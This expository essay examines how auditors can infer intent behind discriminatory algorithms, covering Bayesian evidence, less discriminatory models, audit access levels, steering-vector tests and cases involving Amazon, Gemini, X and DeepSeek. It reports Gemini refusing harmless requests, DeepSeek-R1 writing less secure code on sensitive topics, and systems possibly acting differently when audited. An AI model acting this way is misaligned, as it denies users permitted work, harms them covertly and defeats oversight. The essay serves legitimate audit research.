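Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a credit score of at least 640 and lives outside twelve listed postcodes. Of its applicants, 80 percent of each race have the required score, both inside and outside those postcodes. But 5 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants live in the listed areas. The approval rates are:

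- White: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%
- Black: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%

The impact ratio is 0.58. The lender could have arrived at this rule in at least three ways:

1. **Deliberate exclusion.** A manager wants fewer Black borrowers and lists the twelve postcodes with the highest share of Black residents.
2. **A disparity known and tolerated.** An analyst lists the postcodes because houses there take longer to sell after a default. A colleague reports what this does to Black applicants, and the managers decide that changing the rule is not worth the trouble.
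3. **A proxy learned unnoticed.** Software derives the list from old loan records. Nobody at the lender compares approval rates by race.

Any given applicant would get the same answer from all three lenders. If an auditor changes only the name on an application, no lender's decision changes, but changing the postcode flips the same decisions at all three. Their records of past decisions would also look alike if the same people had applied to each.

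Write f for the rule, which turns an application into a decision, and H for the history behind it. Once f is fixed, the results of an audit do not depend on H:

P(results | f, H) = P(results | f)

Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when different values of it would produce the same data. A larger sample makes the estimate of f more precise, but even an auditor who knew f perfectly could not infer H.

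Kleinberg and colleagues expect discrimination by algorithms to be easier to prove than discrimination by people, because investigators can examine what data and objective the developers chose and can experiment with the finished system. They stress that this requires companies to keep the records and hand them over. A black-box auditor can experiment with the system but cannot see what data and objective its developers chose.

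The audit can still provide some evidence of intent, because some histories are more likely than others to produce a given rule. A manager who wants to exclude Black applicants will probably choose a rule that follows where they live, while an analyst worried about house sales might easily have chosen a different one.

### When a pattern is evidence of intent

Bayes' rule, which Kline and Walters used to estimate whether an employer discriminates, can also show how much a pattern should change an auditor's mind about intent. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before seeing any results, the auditor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that someone at the lender set out to exclude Black applicants. The auditor then finds one of two patterns:

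| Pattern | Probability if intended | Probability if not | Probability of intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average gap in approvals | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% |
| A cutoff that follows a racial boundary but not risk | 0.6 | 0.03 | 51% |

For the average gap, the calculation divides the probability of an intended gap by the probability of any gap:

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 0.07

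For the boundary, it is:

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.030 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.51

The average gap hardly changes the estimate of intent because lenders that don't intend to discriminate often have one too. It is only 1.5 times as likely when a lender intends to discriminate as when it doesn't. The boundary is 20 times as likely, which makes it much stronger evidence, even though lenders that intend to discriminate are less likely to show it than to show an average gap.

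To look for such a boundary, the auditor could submit the same application repeatedly, changing only the address. Suppose approvals fall sharply across a street that divides a mostly white neighbourhood from a mostly Black one. If repayment rates and house prices are the same on both sides, it is hard to think of a business reason for a boundary there. But the auditor needs outside data on repayment rates and house prices, because the lender's responses alone cannot rule out that the boundary reflects differences in them.

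The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.03. If the lender once refused to serve the Black neighbourhood, a model trained on its old records could reproduce the boundary without anyone noticing. Raising the figure to 0.15 to account for this reduces the probability of intent from 51 to 17 percent. An auditor who checks hundreds of streets and reports the most suspicious one should also raise the figure, since some streets will match by chance.

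The starting estimate matters about as much. With the original figures for the boundary, a prior of 1 percent gives a 17 percent probability of intent, and a prior of 20 percent gives 83 percent. Barocas and Selbst think intent is rare, which would support a low prior, but their judgement would be very difficult to check because successful masking leaves few traces.

Multiplying the two ratios would also be a mistake, because the gap and the boundary are not independent evidence. A rule that cuts off a Black neighbourhood will almost always create an average gap, so finding the gap as well adds very little evidence.

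"Intended" in this example means purpose only. The remaining 49 percent includes lenders who knew about the boundary and left it alone.

### Changes over time

An auditor who tests a system for months can detect changes that a single test would miss. Suppose approvals from the twelve postcodes drop on 1 March. If the auditor has been resubmitting the same stored applications every week, and approvals for those drop too, then the cause is a change in the system rather than in the mix of applicants.

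A sudden change is only modest evidence of purpose, because vendors update models and data suppliers change their files for ordinary reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the drop came a week after the lender lost a dispute about serving that neighbourhood and nothing else changed. Even when the date proves little, an investigator can use it to work out whose decisions to ask about. The lack of a sudden change is even weaker evidence against purpose, since a deliberate rule may have been there from the start.

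Checking whether a disparity persists after notice is more useful for distinguishing states of mind. Once someone with the power to change the rule has read a credible report of the disparity, ignorance no longer explains why they keep the rule. If the disparity remains six months later, they probably accepted it knowingly, failed to follow up, or intended it. To use this evidence, an auditor should record who received the report and when, allow enough time for a repair, and then repeat exactly the same test.

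But a company might not want a gap and still leave it in place, because it disputes the measure, has tried a repair that failed, or fears that a repair would be illegal. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, describe *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven cancelled a round of promotions for firefighters after seeing that no Black candidates would be promoted. The Supreme Court held that the cancellation was itself disparate treatment. Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling limits repairs to algorithms, and a cautious company could give that uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing.

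Quickly fixing a disparity doesn't prove that it was unintended, because someone who discriminated on purpose would also have an obvious reason to stop once an auditor noticed.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

A less discriminatory alternative is a different rule or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. If the lender could have predicted repayment equally well without the gap, it cannot claim that its business required the gap. This makes one innocent explanation less plausible, but the gap may still be unintended, because the lender may never have looked for an alternative.

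Such alternatives are probably common. Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals. Two models might each be right about 85 percent of applicants and wrong about a different 15 percent, and one might make far more of its errors on Black applicants. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that when a model has disparate effects, a less discriminatory one almost always exists.

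#### What counts as an alternative

A model that only appears to be a less discriminatory alternative is easy to produce. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give the example of a rule that approves only the people in a lender's old records who repaid, and approves everyone who has applied since. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. Their definition therefore depends on expected performance on future applicants. A court would have to find it reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original model and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

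Hindsight causes a similar problem. Suppose a firm has two models that look equally accurate and equally fair in development, and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, data on the actual applicants show that the other model would have had a smaller gap. That is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't count against the original choice, because the firm had no way of knowing.

No one knows how an alternative would have done with the people the lender rejected, since they had no loans to repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a formal test for limited data, which checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that no alternative exists. As with other null results, failing to find a contradiction would not prove the hypothesis.

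#### Whether accuracy requires a gap

A firm might reply that any accurate model must have a gap, because the groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They define a model's utility as the share of good borrowers it approves, minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ is the relative cost of a bad loan. A rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than:

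U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group who would repay. Group 1 has the higher share.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would repay, and λ is 1. The threshold is then 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A model that approves 80 percent of good borrowers and 20 percent of bad ones has a utility of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so a rule with no gap could match it. Closing the gap would require giving up utility only if the model were extremely accurate.

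However, the calculation assumes we know in advance who will repay. It refutes the general claim that accuracy requires a gap, but it doesn't give the lender a working model.

#### How hard it is to find one

Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better model exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method guaranteed to work on every large case. But they also show that someone with full information about the population could efficiently get as close as they liked to the smallest possible gap. So the difficulty is a reasonable excuse for missing a tiny improvement, but not a large one.

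They also tried a very simple search on the Adult income dataset. They retrained a model 100 times with small random changes, kept the version with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured it on another. The table compares it with the average of the 100 versions:

| Model and what they varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility | How often the chosen version also had the smallest gap on new data |
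|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The gap shrank significantly in all four cases, and the random forests also became slightly better at their task. The search did not significantly reduce the gap on a second, smaller dataset about German credit, where the gap was tiny to begin with.

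The last column is relevant to intent. Laufer and colleagues varied the random forest's training sample solely to reduce the gap, yet 63 percent of the time their search rejected the version that later proved fairest. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore have rejected models on file that look better in hindsight. Those rejections are suspicious only if the firm could see at the time that the models were better.

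#### Estimating what a large model could achieve

An outsider who wants to show that a large commercial model has a better alternative would usually have to train a comparable one, which few people can afford. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a cheaper method based on a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow:

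1. Train small models with different penalties for unequal selection rates.
2. Plot each model's error against its gap. The lower edge of the points is the frontier, the lowest error achieved at each size of gap.
3. Fit a formula with seven constants to this frontier.
4. Put the size of the disputed model and its training data into the formula, which moves the frontier to where it should be for a model that large.
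5. See how far the disputed model is from the new frontier. If it is far away, a model with the same error and a smaller gap should exist.

Since there are only seven constants, Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. Their experiments used far more, with three runs at each of 100 penalties. They tested the method only on artificial data, and found that many sets of constants fitted the same points about equally well. Different fits could predict different frontiers for a large model, so seven models seem to be weak evidence for an accusation.

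Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because the small models will rarely be the best possible, so the true frontier should be even further from the disputed model. That reasoning is sensible, but they also suggest fitting the curve entirely below the observed points, which would make the method somewhat less conservative.

The method also requires the company to disclose the size of its model, the amount of training data and a small sample of that data, which a black-box audit doesn't provide. A large distance from the frontier would show that the company could have reduced the gap, but not whether anyone there knew.

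### Prejudice and prediction

Economists distinguish two reasons for treating groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analysed in 1957, the decision-maker dislikes dealing with a group and will give up some profit to avoid doing so. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow theorised in the early 1970s, the decision-maker uses group membership to predict something they cannot observe directly.

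Suppose a lender thinks credit scores are informative but noisy. To estimate an applicant's true quality, it gives the score a weight of 0.8 and the average for the applicant's group a weight of 0.2. The group averages are 650 and 550, and two applicants both have scores of 600:

- Group A: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 650 = 610
- Group B: 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 550 = 590

If the lender requires an estimate of 600, it approves the first applicant and rejects the second. In effect, applicants from A need a score of 587.5 and applicants from B need 612.5. A lender that disliked group B could choose the same two cutoffs, and an auditor would see no difference between the lenders.

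Statistical discrimination can be intentional, though people sometimes treat it as the unintentional kind. This lender knows each applicant's group and has decided to use it, so it means to treat the two applicants differently, even if it bears neither of them any ill will. If the group averages are wrong, the lender is acting deliberately on a false belief.

Software lets a firm discriminate statistically without deciding to. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral practice that is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it produces a disparate impact. Historically, firms did this on purpose, for instance by using postcodes. But if membership of a group helps predict something a firm cares about, a model can find a proxy for membership, and the firm may know only that the model works well.

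A model can also reproduce prejudice that its developers don't share. If supervisors gave women low ratings out of dislike, a model trained to predict those ratings will give women lower scores too. So finding out whether a gap reflects prejudice or prediction would not settle whether the people now running the system intended it.

### Whose intent is at issue

Several parties usually shape an algorithm's outputs, and they may have different states of mind. Xiang and Raji mention ProPublica's report that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". An advertiser who used this option for a housing advertisement would have excluded people deliberately. Whoever built the option might have had music promoters in mind and never considered housing, or might have considered it and decided the revenue was worth the risk.

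Kleinberg and colleagues separate two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The "screener" scores applicants, and the "trainer" uses past data to produce the screener. People decide what outcome the trainer should aim for, which inputs the screener may use, and which past cases to learn from. Kleinberg and colleagues think these are the choices to scrutinize. They add that a disparity between groups may have nothing to do with these choices, for example if one group had worse schools.

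In a hiring product, different organisations may make different choices. Suppose a vendor's model favours applicants who resemble the client's best-rated staff. One of the client's supervisors marks women down out of prejudice, and its HR department sends the ratings to the vendor without checking them. The vendor has never seen the workforce. Recruiters then open men's profiles more often, out of habit, and the product learns to rank men higher. The supervisor is acting on purpose, the HR department is careless, and the vendor and most of the recruiters may not know they are contributing to the gap. Calling that gap simply intended or unintended would be misleading.

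Knowledge can also be divided so that nobody has all of it. Only the vendor may know that a certain feature correlates with race, and only the client may know that it rejects everyone below a cutoff. An investigator therefore has to ask, for each choice, who made it, what they knew at the time, and whether they could have chosen differently. Even a strong finding that one party's system produced a disparity, like those from the Facebook advertising experiments, doesn't answer these questions.

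### Whether a model can have intent

Xiang and Raji write that "an algorithm cannot possess intent by itself", and they regard it as highly contestable to equate disparate treatment with an algorithm's use of a protected attribute. On their view, any question about intent concerns the people who built, bought or used the system. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly describe algorithms as having no ulterior motives.

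In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define intent so that it could apply to a machine. They start with an agent that chose action a over action a′. The agent intended a to cause an outcome o if a′ would have been just as good for the agent, had a′ been guaranteed to cause o as well. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he could get the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows it will happen.

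The same test works for ad delivery. Suppose a system's only goal is clicks, and a job advertisement gets 800 clicks if it goes mainly to men and 750 if it goes equally to men and women. The system shows it mainly to men.

- If equal delivery were guaranteed to bring 800 clicks too, it would be just as good for the system. The system therefore intends to get the clicks.
- If equal delivery were guaranteed to leave just as few women applying for the job, it would still bring only 750 clicks. The system therefore does not intend to keep women from applying.

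An employer who chose the same delivery to avoid female applicants would fail the second test, because equal delivery would suit that employer just as well if as few women applied.

Ward and colleagues' definition also covers steps towards a goal. Suppose a rental platform rewards its system when a landlord accepts a shortlist, and the landlord rejects any shortlist that includes a Black applicant. If the system has learned this, keeping Black applicants off the list is a means to its reward, so the definition would count it as intended.

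An agent may act for several reasons at once, none of them sufficient alone, so the full definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the other action as good. It also counts an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the agent's action was meant to bring it about, which excludes lucky accidents. Ward and colleagues designed the definition partly to fix an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which implied that an agent could intend an outcome it did not believe it could influence.

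The definition deliberately covers only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. Indirect intent is a broader notion that also includes side effects the agent knows are almost certain. By that standard, Bob would have intended to destroy the car, and a lender that knowingly tolerated a disparity would have intended the disparity. Some disagreements about whether a company "meant" a disparity are about which notion of intent to use.

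The definition is difficult to apply to a real model. In the main version, intent depends on the agent's beliefs about what its actions cause, and a black-box auditor cannot see those beliefs. Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour, which matches the first if the agent always adapts optimally to new circumstances. To use it, an auditor would have to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether its choices change. But a screening model with fixed weights will not adapt unless someone retrains it.

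The two views conflict less than they seem to. Ward and colleagues' definition is useful for describing what a system is optimising for, and in the rental example an engineer could use it to find the reward that needs changing. But it would not show whether the platform's managers knew about the landlord, or what they would have done if they had.

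## What evidence from inside the organisation adds

An investigator needs evidence from inside the company to tell apart the three lenders with the same postcode rule. An email in which someone asked for a map of Black neighbourhoods would point to deliberate exclusion, and an old memo in which someone warned about approval rates would suggest that managers knew about the disparity and tolerated it.

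| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the output changes when the auditor changes the input | Why it changes, and who chose that |
| Source code | Explicit rules, and which inputs the program uses | What a trained model has learned |
| Weights | Whether the model represents sex or race internally, and whether this affects its output | Why training had this result, and who knew |
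| Training records | The objective, the labels and any gaps in the data | How the finished model behaves |
| Internal documents | What people knew, when they knew it and which options they rejected | Whether anyone carried out the plan |
| Testimony | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Whether the witness is honest and remembers correctly |

Training records can show that a company made a choice deliberately without wanting its effects. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, its news feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Outsiders might have noticed that angry posts ranked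 highly, but they could not have known about the factor of five.

### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should, at a minimum, always be able to query the finished model. The same training data or design can produce many different models, so neither shows how a particular model treats applicants. Queries also protect trade secrets, work before a product launches, and let auditors reuse a test when the company changes its model's design.

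For some purposes, Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than black-box access. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires selection rates and impact ratios, which an auditor can estimate from the tool's outputs for a realistic set of applicants. But they accept that queries cannot reveal what developers intended or whether those developers followed good practice.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls for auditors to have two further kinds of access. "White-box" access covers the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data, code and the results of the company's own tests. With queries alone, auditors have to guess which inputs matter and cannot test a model separately from the filters around it. A system can also pass simple statistical tests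 for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased.

They give the example of a chatbot that might answer conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor limited to queries can only compare examples, but one with access to the weights can check whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If it can't, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. If it can, this does not show that the chatbot does adjust them. The image-recognition networks that Lohaus and colleagues trained learned to recognise protected attributes because the researchers penalised unequal selection rates.

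The two papers disagree less than the title of the second suggests, since Cen and Alur also want auditors to have more access when queries cannot answer the question. Much of the argument for access to a model's weights is that it helps auditors find rare failures, such as an unusual input that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Discrimination audits more often measure an average over many ordinary applications, and queries work well for that.

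Internal documents are much more useful than model weights for judging intent. The weights would not distinguish the three lenders, because all three apply the same rule. Casper and colleagues note that training details can help trace a risk to an intentional choice, and that internal test reports show how a developer responded to a problem.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. As of January 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary systems had mostly been limited to querying them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run internal tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or having them work in secure rooms at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements.

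How much data a company shares may also depend on who has the burden of proof. If auditors presume that a system complies until they can show otherwise, the company has little reason to hand over data. Cen and Alur point out that reversing the presumption gives it a reason to do so. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and an audit of 200 pairs produces a confidence interval from −2.4 to 6.4 points. The interval includes values on both sides of 5, so the audit doesn't show whether the gap exceeds the limit. The company therefore passes if the auditor must prove a violation, but fails if the company must prove compliance.

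### The dispute between Kroll and Kim

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, doubted that either reading code or testing it would be enough. Anyone could read the code that contained Heartbleed, a serious internet security flaw, but nobody noticed the flaw for two years. A program may also behave differently depending on its surroundings, even the time of day. Testing shows only what a program does with the inputs the auditor tries, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all.

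They also wrote that a black-box audit reveals very little about why a program treats two inputs differently. Suppose it approves one loan application and rejects another that is almost the same. A programmer may have written a special rule for one, the two may fall on either side of an ordinary cutoff, or the program may be so sensitive that tiny changes flip its decision. More queries can help. If the auditor raises the applicant's income in small steps, an ordinary cutoff should produce a single switch from rejection to approval, while an oversensitive program may switch back and forth. But a special rule could also produce a single switch.

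Kroll and colleagues preferred that systems be designed from the start so that their owners can prove certain facts about them. Pauline Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, agreed that audits cannot identify exactly how discrimination happens. But she argued that auditors still have to examine outcomes, because the cause of bias often lies outside the code, such as in a prejudiced supervisor's ratings.

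Kroll and colleagues describe a design tool in which a company hires a few candidates at random, including some whom the model rates poorly, and then sees how they do. If women do better than predicted, the company can correct the model. Kim replied that this fails if the prejudiced supervisor also rates the new recruits, and might even make the model more confident in its mistake. Her objection seems right for jobs where success depends on someone's opinion. The tool should work better where the outcome is hard to misjudge, such as whether a person clicked on an advertisement.

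They also disagreed about what a company may do after an audit finds a gap. Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the New Haven firefighters case, as a possible legal barrier to correcting an algorithm afterwards. Kim thought they had misread it. New Haven had thrown out the results of particular people who had studied for a test on terms the city had announced, whereas applicants have no similar claim to an old version of a hiring algorithm. She cited *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), in which a federal appeals court let the city replace a promotion test even if it partly wanted more racially balanced results. The decision is good support for changing a system for future applicants, though it concerned a written test, not software.

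### Shifting a concept inside the model

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed the model's internal representation instead of editing the input. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. A concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in these lists, so an auditor can push the numbers towards "feminine" or "masculine" without changing the text.

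The test for gender works like this:

1. Run the model on sentences that suggest a man or a woman to different degrees, and use the differences in its internal numbers to find the gender direction.
2. Take a loan application and replace the applicant's sex with "unknown".
3. At one layer, remove whatever gender signal the application already carries, then add a chosen amount.
4. Repeat this with eleven amounts, from fully masculine (−1) to fully feminine (+1), and record the model's probability that the applicant is a bad credit risk.
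5. Fit a straight line to the results. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

Step 3 can be written as:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here h is the list of numbers for the application, v is the gender direction, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The amount of gender signal already present is ρ, and λ is the amount the auditor adds.

Cyberey and colleagues tried this on 1,000 applicant profiles from a German credit dataset. They also ran two black-box tests, one that changed the stated sex and another that left it out but added names given almost entirely to one sex. Negative numbers mean that the model was less likely to call women bad risks:

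| Model | Stated sex changed (points) | Strongly gendered names (points) | Concept shifted inside (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who changed only the stated sex would have found almost no gap in Llama-3.1-8B and a gap favouring men in Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted for finance. But the internal test showed that both models favoured women. The sizes of the effects are not directly comparable, because the slope measures the change from neutral to fully feminine, while the other columns compare women with men.

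Black-box access was not the whole problem, since a better choice of names also uncovered the gap. But the names had to be very strongly gendered. When Cyberey and colleagues included names that men and women share more evenly, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell to as little as 0.54 points. An auditor might not have known in advance which names to use, and the internal test gave a reason to keep looking.

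The results for race were less consistent. In an artificial trial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the three kinds of test gave very different results:

- Changing the dialect raised the conviction rate for Black defendants by 2.9 points.
- Stating the defendant's race lowered it by 14.7 points.
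- Shifting the concept of race inside the model gave a slope of 19.7 points towards conviction, but only 4.6 when the researchers derived the direction from a different set of texts.

Cyberey and colleagues found that the internal test was generally more consistent than editing the input. For Saul-7B, the two internal results differ by a factor of four. The researchers suggest this is because the directions came from different layers and had different scales, but the difference still makes the larger figure a poor basis for an accusation. A direction based on dialect may also carry information about class or formality, much as names do.

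Some evidence suggests that the gender test changed little else. In the credit task, the influence of factors such as credit history and length of employment shifted by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.07 when the researchers added names. In two other tasks, on university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found gaps below one point, so the internal test does not find bias everywhere.

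The method requires the weights, and it assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which is not true of every concept.

### When an audit goes out of date

An external audit result describes the version of the system that the auditor tested. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) starts from the premise that a full audit can take months, during which the owner may retrain the model or replace it with a different type. An earlier method required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases. This preserves the audit result, but in practice the owner can change little about the model.

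Ajarra and Basu ask instead which new models would leave the audited property unchanged. The property they study most closely is statistical parity, the difference in selection rates between two groups. The owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might adopt, and the auditor looks for those whose gap matches the old one to within some tolerance. They call these the prospect class:

{ f : |μ(f) − μ(f\*)| ≤ ε }

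Here μ is the gap in selection rates, f is a possible new model, ε is the tolerance, and f\* is the permitted model whose gap is closest to the audited one.

Suppose the old model selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women. If a new model selects 40 and 25 percent, the gap is still 15 points, so the audit's figure still applies, even though the impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.63. If the new model selects 45 and 40 percent, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the figure is out of date, even though the change is an improvement. The definition also ignores which group does better, so a model that selects 35 percent of men and 50 percent of women would count as unchanged. An auditor would need to check the direction separately.

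Halving the tolerance requires about four times as much data. If the owner could switch to models of unlimited flexibility, no amount of data would be enough. In experiments with 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student data. With errors of that size, an auditor could track a large disparity but not a subtle one.

The method depends on the owner disclosing its plans, which an outside auditor often cannot require. Without this disclosure, the auditor has to record the date and version of the system and repeat the test after each update. An operator who recognises an audit could also make the system respond differently than it does in ordinary use. Cen and Alur say that the results of black-box AI audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the same system everyone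 else uses.

### Amazon's own brands

In October 2021, two news organisations reported a day apart that Amazon favoured its own products in search results, much as American Airlines had favoured its own flights in the SABRE reservation system. One news organisation worked from outside Amazon, and the other had internal documents.

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes the outside investigation. A script ran 11,342 popular searches from Washington, DC, on a single day in January 2021. The journalists analysed the 3,492 searches whose first page included Amazon's own brands or products sold only on Amazon:

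| | Share of products shown | Share of top spots |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored products | 17.3% | 59.7% |
| Amazon's brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Other brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |

With sponsored products excluded, Amazon's brands made up about 7 percent of products and took 48 percent of the top spots. Being an Amazon brand predicted the top spot better than ratings or the number of reviews did. The journalists could not control for price, because pack sizes and quality varied, so some of the gap could have come from a preference for cheaper goods.

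Amazon denied favouring its brands. About 84 percent of its products in the top spot were labelled "featured from our brands". The company said that these were "merchandising placements" and not search results, but the page's source code placed them among the search results. Without the labelled products, Amazon's share of the unsponsored top spots falls from 48 to about 13 percent. So most of the gap came from a placement that someone at Amazon must have designed to promote its brands. The dispute was partly about whether that counted as rigging the search.

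*Amazon accused of copying products and rigging search results*, by Kalra and Stecklow of Reuters, draws on thousands of pages of internal emails, strategy papers and business plans about Amazon's business in India. A chronology by House Judiciary Committee Democrats quotes their finding that manipulating search results in India was part of a "formal, clandestine strategy" and that senior executives knew of it.

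If Reuters interpreted the documents correctly, they are far better evidence of purpose than any count of top spots in search results. But they concern India, and The Markup studied searches from the United States. Together, the two investigations make it more likely that the American pattern also resulted from a policy, but they don't prove it.

In 2019 an Amazon lawyer told Congress under oath that the company's search algorithms did not favour its own brands. He also said that Amazon did not use "any" data about independent sellers to compete with them, but later in the hearing he spoke only of "individual" sellers' data. A former employee told the news service The Capitol Forum that Amazon examined combined data from several sellers, and that executives chose their words carefully.

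In March 2022 the House Judiciary Committee (2022) asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Amazon had obstructed Congress. Amazon had called the press reports misunderstandings and speculation, but refused to provide records of its internal investigation. The referral was an accusation, not a court's finding. The refusal is weak evidence by itself, since companies often withhold such records for ordinary legal reasons.

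### Gemini's image errors

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it added people of various races to historical scenes where they did not belong, such as pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Some critics concluded that Google had set out to avoid showing white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation the next day.

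According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for something general, such as football players, but the tuning had not allowed for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

So the critics were right that someone had deliberately adjusted how Gemini depicted race, but on Google's account nobody wanted the historical errors. Google gave this account while under heavy criticism and did not publish internal records to support it. The account is still plausible, because the errors embarrassed Google and brought it no obvious benefit. But it leaves open whether staff had tested historical requests before the launch, which would help distinguish carelessness from an unforeseeable mistake. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images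 of people in August 2024, with a newer model.

### Elon Musk's engagement on X

In a November 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found a sudden change in engagement on X around 13 July 2024, the day its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump for president. Views of Musk's posts rose by about 138 percent and reposts by about 238 percent, well above the increases for the other prominent accounts in the comparison.

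A change to the algorithm could explain the jump, but so could a real surge of interest. A gunman had shot at Trump that day, and Musk was becoming a central figure in the campaign. The researchers could not check by resubmitting stored inputs, because both Musk's posts and his audience were changing.

X had already published the structure of its recommendation system. Cen and Alur note that the public could learn from it that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user follows. The published structure does not show whether anyone adjusted the system in July 2024. A dated record of engineering changes would be much better evidence of that.

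French prosecutors may be able to obtain such records. In 2025 they began investigating complaints that X had manipulated its algorithm, which is a broader question than Musk's engagement in one month. X denied the allegation, called the investigation politically motivated and declined to hand over its algorithm. In February 2026 investigators searched the company's French offices, and prosecutors summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. The investigation was still open then and had grown to cover X's chatbot, Grok.

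### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. Without such a mention, about 19 percent of its programs had serious security flaws. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27 percent did. CrowdStrike tested many combinations of words, so an example picked for its large effect probably overstates the typical effect.

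CrowdStrike ran the model from its published weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have been the cause. The model also refused about 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that the pattern was deliberate sabotage of code for disfavoured groups. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that this had taught the model to associate certain names with something negative, which then affected its code. That would resemble Gemini's case, where the training was deliberate and the result accidental. But Google confirmed its part in Gemini's case, while CrowdStrike was offering a hypothesis from outside DeepSeek. Researchers could use the public weights to test whether such an association affects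 the code, but to find out whether anyone at DeepSeek wanted or knew about the effect, they would need the company's training records and internal messages.

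## How courts and regulators infer intent from patterns

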